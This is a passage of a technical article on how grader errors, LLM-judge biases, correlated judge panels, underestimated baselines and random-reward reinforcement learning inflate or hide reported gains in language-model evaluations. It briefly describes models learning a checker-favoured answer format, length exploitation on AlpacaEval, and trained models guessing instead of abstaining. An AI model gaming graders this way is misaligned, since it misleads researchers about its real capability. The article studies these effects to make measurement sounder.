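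observed accuracy = a × (1 − FNR) + (1 − a) × FPR = FPR + (1 − FPR − FNR) × a

If both models have the same error rates, subtracting one observed accuracy from the other removes the first FPR, and

observed gain = (1 − FPR − FNR) × true gain

Error rates that are the same for both models therefore shrink a gain but can't create one. Gupta and Joshi report rates that Cai and colleagues measured on MATH-500. A rule-based checker had a false negative rate of 10.4% and no false positives, so a true gain of one point would appear as 0.9 points. An LLM judge had a false negative rate of 16.2% and a false positive rate of 33.6%, so the same gain would appear as 0.5 points. Detecting this halved gain would take about four times as many questions if the random error stayed the same.

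A grader can give a nearly correct score and still be bad at measuring gains. With the rates above, a model with a true accuracy of 70% would score 62.7% under the rule-based checker and 68.7% under the judge. The judge's score is closer only because the wrong answers it accepts mostly offset the correct answers it rejects, but both kinds of error shrink the measured difference between models.

The error rates may also differ between models. The observed gain is then

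observed gain = (1 − FPR − FNR) × true gain + (FNR − FNR′) × a′ + (FPR′ − FPR) × (1 − a′)

where FNR and FPR are the old model's rates, and the marks denote the new model's rates and true accuracy. Suppose both models solve 70% of the questions and the grader accepts no wrong answers, but it rejects 4% of the old model's correct answers and only 2% of the new one's. The observed scores are 67.2% and 68.6%, a gain of 1.4 points between equally good models. Testing more questions would only make this false gain look more certain.

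By the same formula, a one-point difference in false negative rates shifts the gain by 0.9 points at 90% accuracy but by only 0.3 points at 30%. A difference in false positive rates matters more at low accuracy, because a weak model produces more wrong answers that the grader could accept.

Unequal error rates can also hide a real improvement. Huang, Zeng and colleagues found that the Hugging Face checker rejected a larger share of correct answers from stronger models, averaging about 8% for two DeepSeek reasoning models. They attribute this to harder problems, which only strong models solve and whose answers are often more complicated to write. If a new model's one-point gain comes entirely from problems where the grader rejects half of the correct answers, the observed gain is half a point. Gupta and Joshi cite an extreme case in which a verifier that works without reference answers rejected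 49% of correct responses on the hardest quarter of problems but 0.6% on the easiest quarter.

One-sided errors can reverse a comparison. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, compared ways of estimating how likely a model's answers to open-ended factual questions are to be right. Exact matching against a list of references rejected 48 of 115 correct answers and accepted none of 26 wrong ones. Estimates adjusted to fit the exact-match labels looked better than the model's stated confidence under those labels, but worse under human labels. Each time exact matching rejected a correct answer, it favoured whichever estimate gave that answer a lower chance of being right. On a fresh set of questions, the reversal was much smaller and could have been due to chance.

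Drawing more rollouts doesn't remove these errors. A model tends to write its answer to a question in the same form each time, so the grader tends to repeat the same mistake. Gupta and Joshi report a correlation of 0.53 between grading failures across eight rollouts of a question, though they note that shared difficulty may explain part of it. By the formula for grouped questions, eight rollouts with that correlation average out grading mistakes only about as well as 1.7 independent ones. The grading term in the variance of a gain, G/n, is therefore not divided by the number of rollouts.

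### Training towards the accepted format

Reinforcement learning can produce unequal error rates by itself, because the reward comes from a grader. Suppose a model correctly solves a problem in all eight rollouts of a GRPO group but writes two of the answers in a form that the checker rejects. The average reward is 0.75, so the six accepted rollouts get weights of about +0.6 and the two rejected ones about −1.7. Training then makes the rejected form less probable. Gupta and Joshi distinguish systematic errors like these, which depend on some property of the response, from random errors, and a model can learn to avoid the systematic ones.

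If training lowers the checker's false negative rate from 4% to 2%, a model that solves 70% of the problems gains 1.4 points without solving any more of them. The risk is greatest when a paper compares a trained model with its starting model, or with one trained by a method that doesn't use the checker's verdicts, such as supervised fine-tuning. Models trained by two reinforcement-learning methods with the same reward will both learn the accepted format, so most of the effect cancels unless one learns it faster.

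Producing a requested format is a useful skill, but it isn't the better reasoning that such papers usually claim. Regrading both models' saved responses with a more tolerant grader can separate the two without new training. If the lead shrinks from 1.4 points to nearly zero, most of it came from format. Chen and colleagues guard against this problem in StudyBench by rewarding their GRPO runs only with the rules, then using the rules and the judge together for the final scores.

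Huang, Zeng and colleagues tested a hybrid grader that suits this purpose. It applies rules first, then sends the answers they reject to an LLM judge. With the best judge they tried, the hybrid accepted 99.6% of correct answers on MATH, compared with 95.1% for rules alone. On Skywork-OR1, the hardest of the four datasets, it accepted 97.6%, compared with 87.7%. At least 98% of the accepted answers were still correct.

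A strict reward may also make training less effective, because it penalizes correct answers. Huang, Zeng and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model with a hybrid reward, and it averaged 57.3% on six benchmarks, compared with 55.0% for the same recipe with rules alone. The difference was 5.1 points on AIME, where the answers are integers and format should matter little, so the model probably learned more mathematics. Each score comes from the best checkpoint of one run, which is weak evidence for a difference of 2.3 points. However, the hybrid reward's advantage was also 1.9 points after training on Skywork-OR1, and 3.6 points on GPQA Diamond after training on general science.

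### Correcting a score with human labels

If the error rates are known, the formula for observed accuracy can be solved for the true one:

true accuracy = (observed accuracy − FPR) / (1 − FPR − FNR)

Epidemiologists make the same correction when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. In the earlier example, dividing 67.2% by 0.96 and 68.6% by 0.98 gives 70% for both models, which removes the false gain.

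The correction needs a separate error rate for each model. If researchers pooled the two models' answers and used the average false negative rate of 3%, the corrected scores would be 69.3% and 70.7%, and the false gain would grow from 1.40 points to 1.44. A published error rate for the checker has the same problem, because it comes from other models' answers.

Measuring the rates takes many labels. To estimate a false negative rate of about 3% to within one point, with 95% confidence, the number of correct answers that people must identify and compare with the grader's verdicts is

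n = 1.96² × 0.03 × 0.97 / 0.01² ≈ 1,100

If the model is right 70% of the time, they have to read about 1,600 randomly chosen answers to find that many correct ones, and then do the same for the second model. The correction would still leave an uncertainty of about ±1.0 point in the gain, before counting any error from questions, rollouts or training. Reducing it to ±0.5 points would take about 4,400 correct answers per model. These numbers are for independent answers, so repeated rollouts of the same questions would reduce the uncertainty less.

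Reading only the answers where an error is likely takes much less work. A strict checker's errors are mostly among its rejections, since nearly everything it accepts is correct. On MATH-500 with one rollout per question, a model with a true accuracy of 70% and a false negative rate of 3% would have about 160 rejected answers, of which about ten would be correct. Reading all 160 for each model would correct both scores for these errors without any sampling error. With several rollouts per question, identical answers to the same question need to be read only once. If an LLM judge also accepts wrong answers, the accepted ones need checking too.

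Adding a second grader can further reduce the number of responses that people need to read, because they can check only those on which the two graders disagree. Wang and colleagues read 40 of their 127 disagreements and could assess 34. Those 34 give an estimate that the checker was wrong on 8.7% of all responses, with a standard error of roughly 0.7 points. This method assumes that both graders are right whenever they agree, which fails if they share a weakness or if the reference is wrong.

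Feng and colleagues avoided that assumption. From 998 answers, they labelled all 167 on which their own grader disagreed with any of three LLM judges, plus a random 233 of the remaining 831. They weighted each of the random answers by about 3.6 to account for the ones they did not label. They found that about 30% of the answers the dataset labelled incorrect were actually correct, while about 4% of those it labelled correct were wrong.

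Human labels also contain errors. Feng and colleagues' two annotators disagreed on 44 of the 400 answers, and a third person decided those cases. In *Omni-MATH*, where annotators mostly compared a final answer with a reference, they initially disagreed on three of 100 answers and settled all three by discussion. Human correction is therefore more reliable for mathematics than for open-ended questions, if someone also checks the references.

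## Preference judges and win rates in alignment papers

Many alignment papers train models for open-ended tasks that have no reference answer, such as giving advice or drafting an email. They usually measure quality with a win rate. For each prompt, an LLM judge compares the model's response with one from a fixed baseline model and picks the better one. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge picks the model's response, with a tie usually counting as half a win.

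AlpacaEval 2, a common benchmark of this kind, has 805 prompts and uses GPT-4 Turbo as both baseline and judge. The judge gives a probability that the model's response is better, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, 2024). Arena-Hard has 500 prompts and an older GPT-4 baseline. MT-Bench has 80 two-turn prompts and no baseline, so its judge rates each response on a ten-point scale.

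When a grader checks an answer against a reference, a person can usually tell whether the grade is right. But two reasonable people may prefer different drafts of the same email, so researchers can only test a preference judge by comparing its choices with human votes. Changing the baseline or the judge also changes the win rate, even if the model's responses stay the same.

### The standard error of a win rate

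If the judge picks one winner per prompt, the win rate has the same standard error formula as an accuracy score, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the win rate and n is the number of prompts. At a win rate of 50%, the standard error is 2.9 points for 300 prompts, 2.2 for Arena-Hard and 1.8 for AlpacaEval 2.

In *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization*, Li and Xu (2026) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with their method, UIDPO, and with SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model. On AlpacaEval 2, SimPO led by 51.9% to 49.0% with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, but UIDPO led by 63.2% to 60.8% with Llama-3.3-70B as judge. Each score has a standard error of about 1.75 points. If the two scores are treated as independent, their difference has a standard error of 2.5 points, so neither lead is significant, and the minimum detectable difference is about 7 points. Li and Xu reasonably call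 the methods comparable.

If the two models' results have a correlation of 0.5, a paired comparison lowers the minimum detectable difference to 4.9 points, but detecting a one-point difference would still take about 19,600 prompts.

Judges that give probabilities produce somewhat smaller errors, since a close call counts as roughly half a win. *SimPO* (2024) lists 1.4 points for a win rate of 40.5%, where the formula gives 1.7. (The column heading says "standard deviation", but the values are standard errors.)

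The formula can also expose mistakes in published tables. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter—If You Train Them Right* (2026) lists 16 AlpacaEval 2 win rates with standard errors, and 14 of the standard errors match the formula almost exactly. The two exceptions are for the highest win rates. One of these, for the paper's own method, is 36.65% with a reported standard error of 0.92, but the formula gives 1.70. Either the reported win rate or its standard error is probably wrong.

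Judges don't always repeat their verdicts. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) ran four judges ten times each on the same responses at temperature zero. Two runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro disagreed on 4.9% of Arena-Hard verdicts. If those changes are independent across prompts, they contribute only about 0.7 points to the total standard error of 2.2. Most of the error comes from the choice of prompts. In the paper's ranking of ten models, six of the nine neighbouring pairs were statistically indistinguishable under this judge, and removing its run-to-run variation did not change that number.

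### Length, position and self-preference

A judge's bias creates a false gain when it favours one of the two models, as unequal grading error rates do. Post-training often changes the features that judges respond to, such as length, formatting and resemblance to the judge's own writing.

Response length has the best-documented effect on win rates. When Dubois and colleagues asked Claude 2.1 to answer in as much detail as possible, its win rate rose from 15.7% to 24.4%. A training method that only taught a model to write longer answers could produce a similar gain.

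More recent judges differ in how they respond to length. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, compares their preferences with those of human annotators. GPT-4o-mini favoured longer responses 11.3 points more than the annotators did, and Phi-4-mini 2.0 points less. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) added padding to one of two responses. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded the padding, but all five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, penalised it. This is compatible with the *PRIMEAPE* result, because a judge can favour extra detail and penalise filler. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports almost no length bias in 21 judges on MT-Bench, but cautions that it used only one prompt format and one measure of length.

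Researchers need to test the judge they use. *Judging the Judges* (2026) describes a test with two kinds of response pairs: one response is padded in the first kind and truncated in the second. A judge that favors length picks the longer response in both, while a judge that responds to quality picks the unpadded response in the first and the complete response in the second.

Position bias is a preference for whichever response comes first or second. Lukassen and colleagues swapped the order and counted how many more verdicts changed than on a plain repeat. The increase was 37 and 21 verdicts per hundred for the two judges from 2024, but at most six for those from 2026. The judges in *PRIMEAPE* still showed the bias when comparing overall quality, choosing the first slot in both orders in 16.4% of comparisons and the second slot in both orders in 5.4%.

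Randomising the order of the responses, or judging both orders, stops position bias from favouring either model on average. The bias still makes a real gain look smaller, because a verdict that depends only on position contains no information about quality. If 22% of verdicts depend only on position and the affected prompts are otherwise typical, a true gain of one point appears as about 0.8.

Self-preference is harder to measure, because a strong model may prefer its own responses because they are better. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Judges Matters* that a common measure of self-preference correlated at 0.95 with response quality. They instead compared how different judges treated the same model family's responses. In all four open-weight families, judges from the family favoured its responses by 3.4 to 8.4 points more than other judges did.

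A judge's bias toward its own writing can extend to models trained on that writing. *Preference Leakage* (2025) tested small models after supervised fine-tuning on data from different large models. In most comparisons, the judge strongly preferred the model trained on its own outputs. If a paper uses the same model to write the training data and judge the results, part of the gain may come from imitating the judge.

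### Length-controlled win rates

The creators of AlpacaEval originally left length uncontrolled because human annotators also tended to prefer longer responses. Developers then began to exploit the preference to climb the leaderboard. Dubois and colleagues responded in 2024 with a regression that estimates what the win rate would be if the model's responses were as long as the baseline's. For each prompt x, it predicts

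P(judge prefers the model) = logistic(θ + φ × tanh(ΔL/s) + ψ × γ_x)

Here θ is the model's general advantage over the baseline, ΔL is the difference in length and s is the standard deviation of that difference. γ_x is the difficulty of the prompt, and ψ describes how strongly that difficulty affects this model. The tanh function limits the effect of very large length differences. After fitting the regression, one sets the length term to zero and averages the predictions over all prompts.

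Correcting for length removed most of its effect on win rates in a direct test. When GPT-4 Turbo was told to be concise or detailed, its raw win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, but its length-controlled win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. Claude 2.1's length-controlled win rate still rose 5.0 points when it was told to give more detail, though some of that gain may reflect better answers.

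Length control also raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of anonymous responses, from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. The improvement has a p-value of 0.07, so it could be due to chance. A high correlation across models of very different ability is weak evidence that the benchmark can rank two nearly equal ones.

The choice between raw and length-controlled win rates can reverse a result. Li and Xu trained Mistral-7B with two versions of their reward, producing one model whose responses averaged 2,895 tokens and another whose responses averaged 1,550. The model with longer responses had the higher raw win rate, 33.3% to 23.2%, but the lower length-controlled rate, 31.3% to 34.3%.

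Such large differences in length also make the correction less reliable. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the regression needs both short and long responses from each model, and that AlpacaEval doesn't check for this. If nearly all of a model's responses are long, the regression can't separate the effect of length from the effect of the model's quality. Extra length also sometimes adds useful information, so the correction may remove a real improvement along with the bias.

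Length-controlled win rates remain standard in this literature. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) uses them as its primary measure, and Li and Xu report win rates with and without length control. Because the regression estimates φ for each model, it can in principle also correct for a judge that favors shorter responses. It does not correct for formatting bias or self-preference unless researchers add terms for them.

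### Repeating a comparison with another provider's judge

When human votes are unavailable, researchers can check a conclusion by repeating the comparison with a judge from another company. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested how far that check can be trusted. In this preregistered study, Han and Kim fixed their hypotheses, prompt and analysis code before collecting the main results. Five judges from three providers assessed 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons, which covered 33 pairs drawn from nine models. Each comparison had one human vote, and each judge saw the two responses in both orders. If a judge's choice changed with the order, Han and Kim counted a tie.

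Agreement on individual comparisons was low, with a median Cohen's kappa of 0.22 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Han and Kim had predicted that rankings would still be stable, with a median rank correlation above 0.8. The median was 0.67, and individual judges ranged from 0.17 to 0.89.

The table compares the judges' rankings with the human ranking. It also compares their conclusions with the human conclusions on the 23 pairs where the human preference was significant.

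| Source of the conclusion | Pairs ranked differently from humans, of 36 | Significant conclusions, of 23 | Conclusions matching humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 23 | 22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2 | 23 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 6 | 19 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 | 17 | 15 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 15 | 14 | 7 |
| Haiku and Flash-Lite agree | – | 23 | 22 |
| Haiku and Luna agree | – | 8 | 7 |
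| Flash-Lite and Luna agree | – | 8 | 7 |

Haiku's conclusions replicated under Flash-Lite in all 23 cases but under Luna in only eight. Across the three low-cost judges, an average of 80% of single-judge conclusions were correct, compared with 90% of replicated conclusions. All of the improvement came from filtering out Luna's mistakes. Replication between Haiku and Flash-Lite did not improve accuracy, because their only wrong conclusion was one they shared.

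A second judge can therefore reveal an unreliable one, but agreement between two judges doesn't prove both are right. The result also depends heavily on Luna, which ran with its reasoning turned off. Han and Kim registered a sixth judge but dropped it after seeing some results, citing logistical reasons.

The effect of the gap's size is less clear. With about 120 comparisons per pair, a human win rate had to be roughly nine points from 50% to be significant, so the 23 pairs have large gaps. Adding the ten closer pairs changed the benefit of replication from 10 to 12.5 points, a small difference given the uncertainty. For the 23 pairs with a human gap of at least ten points, 25 verdicts from Haiku or Flash-Lite were enough to identify the human preference in 22 cases. More verdicts can't correct a judge whose preferences differ from people's. Even with as many as 100, Opus failed to identify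 the human preference reliably in eight cases and Luna in 16.

*Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) argues that a judge's inconsistency and its disagreement with humans both depend on the quality gap within a pair, and that the close comparisons behind most inconsistency often matter least for the overall ranking. This is reassuring when the models being ranked are very different. But a claim of a one-point gain depends on a close comparison, and Han and Kim's results don't show that any judge can get such comparisons right.

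Han and Kim also measured how often the judges disagreed with the human vote at the same time. In comparisons where none of the three low-cost judges declared a tie, all three opposed the human vote 15.8% of the time. The expected rate would be 3.5% if their disagreements were independent. Han and Kim caution that this doesn't prove the judges share errors, because each comparison has only one user's vote. If that user chose the response most people would consider worse, every competent judge would disagree with the vote. Two exploratory findings suggest that noisy votes explain much of the overlap. All three judges reached the same wrong conclusion on only one of the 23 pairs, where individual votes average out, and joint disagreement was less common when the human gap was larger.

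The judges had systematic preferences, though not always for their own provider. Compared with human voters, Opus favoured Anthropic's models over other providers' by 17 points and Flash-Lite favoured Google's by 19, while Haiku disfavoured Anthropic's by 14. Replicating a result with a different provider's judge therefore doesn't guarantee that the biases will cancel.

Ayyagari found similar disagreement without human votes. Of 15 expected orderings between two models, 12 held in every run with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, but only 8 held in every run with every judge. These counts show how often the conclusion depends on the judge, but not which judge is correct.

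### Replacing a judge with a newer one

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested whether upgrading a judge reliably makes it more accurate. They compared four Qwen3 models, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive MiniMax releases on four datasets with human or reference judgments. Of 18 tests between neighbouring versions, only two were significant after correction, both for the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters in Qwen3. On LLMBar, a set of 419 deliberately misleading comparisons, that step raised accuracy from 46.3% to 61.7%.

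These tests can't rule out small improvements. If two judges disagree about correctness on 10% of LLMBar's examples, the minimum detectable difference is about 4.3 points, even before correction. Neighbouring MiniMax releases differed by at most 2.2 points. The results also show that progress on one dataset may not carry over to another. On PandaLM, a broader set of comparisons, the largest Qwen3 model scored 76.9% and the smallest 77.9%.

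Better judges showed less position bias, but they still had some. The smallest Qwen3 model changed 32% of its LLMBar verdicts when the two responses swapped places, and MiniMax-M2.7 changed 14.7%. Upgrading the judge can therefore change a win rate through either accuracy or bias, so researchers who switch judges should also regrade the baseline's responses.

### Panels that share errors

Adding judges to a panel helps less when they make the same mistakes. If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of ρ, the panel provides as much information as k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent judges, which is the same formula used for grouped questions.

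In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured the correlation between nine models from seven families as they judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise that number above about 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of the items and its best member on 71.8%. On two related datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

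Kohli's reference answers came from 100 people per item, so a single unusual voter can't explain the shared errors, though one might in Han and Kim's study. The task is quite different from judging open-ended responses, but a check on RewardBench, which contains pairs of responses, gave a similar value, 2.0. Panels can still beat the average judge, which is useful if nobody knows which judge is best.

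*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that ten judges built from five small open-weight models were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. More capable judges shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from different providers and averaged 92% accuracy, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges.

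Treating every vote from a panel of judges as independent makes the error bar too narrow. Hossain and colleagues compared preferred with rejected responses in samples of 100 pairs. In one sample, pooling 1,000 votes from ten judges gave a significant z-score (the estimate divided by its standard error) of 2.03, but counting each pair once gave 1.52, which is not significant. In one category of prompts, 28% of samples were significant only when the votes were pooled, but at most 2% were in mathematics.

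For a win rate, the problem is larger than the error correlation suggests, because judges also vote together when they are right. If each judge has accuracy a, errors are equally likely in both directions and the two models are equally good, the correlation between votes is

r = (2a − 1)² + 4a(1 − a)ρ

The correlation r is 0.87 for the three frontier judges. The table gives values in points for a win rate of 50% on 805 prompts, using the accuracies and correlations that Hossain and colleagues measured.

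| Judges | Standard error, votes pooled | Standard error, correlation included | How a true one-point gain appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| One frontier judge | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.84 |
| Three frontier judges | 1.0 | 1.7 | 0.84 |
| Ten open-weight judges | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.26 |

Adding two frontier judges barely reduces the error, because most of it comes from the choice of prompts. The ten open-weight judges have the smallest error bar but would be the worst at detecting a gain, because their 63% accuracy shrinks the measured gain to about a quarter of its true size.

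Researchers can calculate the correct error bar without estimating r by averaging the judges' votes on each prompt, then taking the standard error across prompts, treating each average as one result. This accounts for any correlation between the votes, but not for a bias that all the judges share. Detecting a shared bias requires a comparison with human votes.

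## Under-measured baselines and selected checkpoints

A gain can be misleading even when the grader is unbiased and every error bar is correct. The measured baseline may be too low, or the final score may come from whichever of several checkpoints happened to score highest.

### Starting scores that are too low

*Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, 2025) examines seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for language models. It compares the score each paper reported for its model before reinforcement learning with the score in Qwen's official releases or in the standardised tests by Hochlehnert and colleagues. Most of the papers had reported much lower starting scores, so it was unclear how much their methods had improved the models. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored below the properly measured starting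 model.

One of the seven papers, *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialised in mathematics. It reports a starting score of 49.4% on MATH-500, but Hochlehnert and colleagues had measured 64.3% for the same model. Rewarding the model for any response that contained a boxed answer, right or wrong, raised its score to 63.2%, which is 13.8 points above the paper's own baseline but 1.1 points below the one Hochlehnert and colleagues measured.

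Baobao Algorithm Notes' *Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?*, a summary of the critique, lists the faults alleged in the other six:

- In *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, the starting model failed to follow the answer format on GSM8K. With the usual boxed format, it outscored the trained model.
- In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, the trained model did not beat the starting model's official score.
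- *Reinforcing General Reasoners without Verifiers* used temperature zero, which Qwen3's documentation advises against.
- The papers on entropy minimisation and on training with a single example used temperatures that were too low for the baseline.
- In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, the starting scores were much lower than other people obtain, probably because of different settings.

The single-example paper reports the largest jump, from 36.0% to 73.6% on MATH-500 for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Shao and colleagues raised the same starting model from 36.2% to 60.4% without training, by making every response begin with "Let's solve this using Python." That gain is almost two thirds the size of the one from training, though the trained model still scored 13.2 points higher.

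Chandak and colleagues concede that some of their comparisons are "not fully fair", because Qwen's official scores come from few-shot prompts, which include a few worked examples, while some of the trained models answered zero-shot, with no examples. They argue that training which improves reasoning should at least beat adding examples to a prompt, which requires no training.

A more serious weakness is that they compared published numbers instead of running the trained models themselves. If a better setup added 15 points to both the starting model and the trained one, the gain would stay the same. Shao and colleagues provide evidence against such an equal increase for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They tested the untrained model on MATH-500 with five prompts.

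| Prompt | Score before training (%) | Responses with a readable answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 49.4 | 78.9 |
| "Math Problem:" | 55.8 | 72.1 |
| From Hochlehnert and colleagues | 61.6 | 93.1 |
| From SimpleRL-Zoo | 63.2 | 85.4 |
| Latin placeholder text | 68.8 | 84.1 |

They then trained and tested the model with each prompt. Final scores were similar with the default, "Math Problem:" and SimpleRL-Zoo prompts, although starting scores had differed by up to 14 points. A better prompt therefore raised the starting score much more than the final score, so the gain shrank by most of the increase in the starting score.

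*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post about these tests, acknowledges that prompt sensitivity can give different papers different baselines, but maintains that the team's main results hold under several prompts. The direction of the gains does hold, but their size does not.

A baseline can also lose to the trained model for reasons unrelated to prompts. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) describes papers that give the trained model a larger evaluation budget than the baseline, and models that learn to answer confidently where they used to abstain. On a four-option multiple-choice test, a model that guesses on 4% of the questions instead of abstaining gains one point on average, with no new knowledge.

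### Gains from random rewards

*Spurious Rewards* had a low baseline, but it became well known for finding that random rewards could raise a model's math score. Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and set each reward by coin flip, regardless of whether the answer was correct. The model's MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points to 70.8%, compared with 29.1 points to 78.5% with correct rewards. Checkpoint selection doesn't explain the gain, because they reported the score at the end of training, averaged over ten steps. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little from random rewards or got worse.

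Part of the gain probably comes from format. Under the default prompt, the untrained model gave a readable answer in 78.9% of its responses. If the other responses had been right as often as the readable ones, it would have scored 62.6% instead of 49.4%, which is close to the 63.2% it reached after training that rewarded any boxed answer. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found that Qwen's chat template lowers the base model's score substantially. In their replication, training largely brought the model back to the base model's score without the template.

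Training also changed how the model solved problems. Before training, it wrote Python code in 65% of its responses, although it had no way to run the code. Those responses were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Random rewards eventually raised the share of responses with code to 95.6%. In Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, co-author Nathan Lambert concludes that much of RLVR's effect on these models is to make them use code more often. A prompt that forced the model to start with Python raised its score to 64.4%, and the placeholder text raised it to 68.8%. Nearly all of the improvement was therefore possible without changing any weights.

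### Clipping

None of this explains why random rewards would improve a model's habits. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, so random rewards should weaken each habit as often as they strengthen it.

Shao and colleagues suspect the cause is clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far one round of updates can move a token's probability. Once the probability has risen by more than 20%, the algorithm ignores updates that would raise it further but still applies those that would lower it. After a fall of more than 20%, it does the opposite. A token with a probability of 0.85 would have to reach 1.02 to hit the upper limit, which is impossible, so that limit never affects it. For a token with a probability of 0.02, the upper limit is 0.024. On balance, clipping makes likely tokens more likely, along with the habits that consist of them.

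Oertell, Zhan and colleagues saw the same tendency in a much simpler problem with two equally good actions. GRPO drifted towards whichever action was more likely at the start, while REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm, did not.

The evidence from language models conflicts. When Shao and colleagues switched clipping off, the model did not improve on average, though a few seeds reached high scores. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the same model and found that runs often improved without clipping and could decline with it. Both groups saw large differences between runs, so chance may explain the disagreement.

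Chen and colleagues also calculate that clipping contributes at most about a seventeenth as much as the rest of the update. Clipping could still matter over many updates, because under random rewards the rest of the update points in a new direction each time and mostly cancels out, while a bias keeps pushing the same way. The effect of a steady push grows in proportion to the number of updates, and that of a random one grows only with the square root, so a steady push one seventeenth the size would catch up after about 17², or 290, updates.

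They propose instead that strong models benefit because random rewards damage them less. If c of the G rollouts in a group are correct, random rewards reduce the total push towards correct answers by c(G − c)/G on average. With 16 rollouts, the reduction is 4 when 8 are correct and 3 when 12 are. But c(G − c)/G is also the entire push that correct rewards would have given, so random rewards give no push towards correct answers on average. The formula can explain why training is steadier for strong models, but not why they improve.

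### Contamination

The model may have already seen the test. Wu and colleagues tested for this by giving models the first 60% of each problem's text and counting how often the models reproduced the rest word for word.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (%) | Llama3.1-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 3.8 |
| AMC, larger version | 42.2 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0 | 0 |

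The Qwen model also correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems. This is hard to explain unless the problems were in its pretraining data, since the rate falls to zero on the two newest tests.

Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems of up to 20 steps that no model could have seen. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on problems of five and ten steps. Random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined the model's performance. They conclude that contamination is the main cause of the gains on MATH-500. However, their problems also differ from MATH-500 in being pure calculation, often with long decimal answers, and nearly correct answers earned partial reward.

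Results on AIME fit their conclusion. Shao and colleagues report that random rewards added 10.2 points on the 2024 contest, while rewards other than the correct one changed the 2025 score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. Each year has only thirty questions, so the contrast is only suggestive. They also found that the model stays accurate when someone changes the numbers in familiar problems, so it isn't simply reciting answers, though it may have memorised the type of solution.

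Two later studies found gains that contamination can't easily explain. Chen and colleagues used random rewards to train a Llama model that had already been trained on answers from DeepSeek-R1, and its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps. This is a weak counterexample, because they describe the models behind this one as contaminated too, and the 65.6% baseline may again have been too low. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a similar model, scored about 87% in tests by Yuan and colleagues, even with greedy decoding.

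Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. They used synthetic arithmetic problems and saved checkpoints of OLMo-2, whose training data is public. They trained two neighbouring checkpoints 16 times each on identical rollouts with identical random rewards. The checkpoint from the end of ordinary pretraining gained 0.6 points on average, while the other, which had just begun a further stage on selected, higher-quality data, gained 4.5. With a different set of rollouts, the gains were 2.9 and 13.7. Because both checkpoints received the same rollouts and rewards, the difference must lie in what each had already learned.

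In another test, they replaced the questions with random tokens. The best of 32 runs still rose from 20.5% to 68.5% when the prompt kept its instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning. Without the instruction, scores stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The model apparently learned to follow the instruction, which is close to the format explanation.

Gupta and Joshi still called the question open in October 2026, because the studies use different prompts, models and clipping settings. More than one explanation could also be true. Contamination and pretraining on code could give a model abilities that a poor prompt hides, while clipping or luck determines whether a particular run brings them out. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Mirage or Method?* that surprising results in reinforcement learning depend on how well the model already suits the task.

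There is more agreement about what the gains mean. In their February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues write that random rewards can produce large gains that "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". The ICML version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing new methods on several model families and including a random-reward run as a control.

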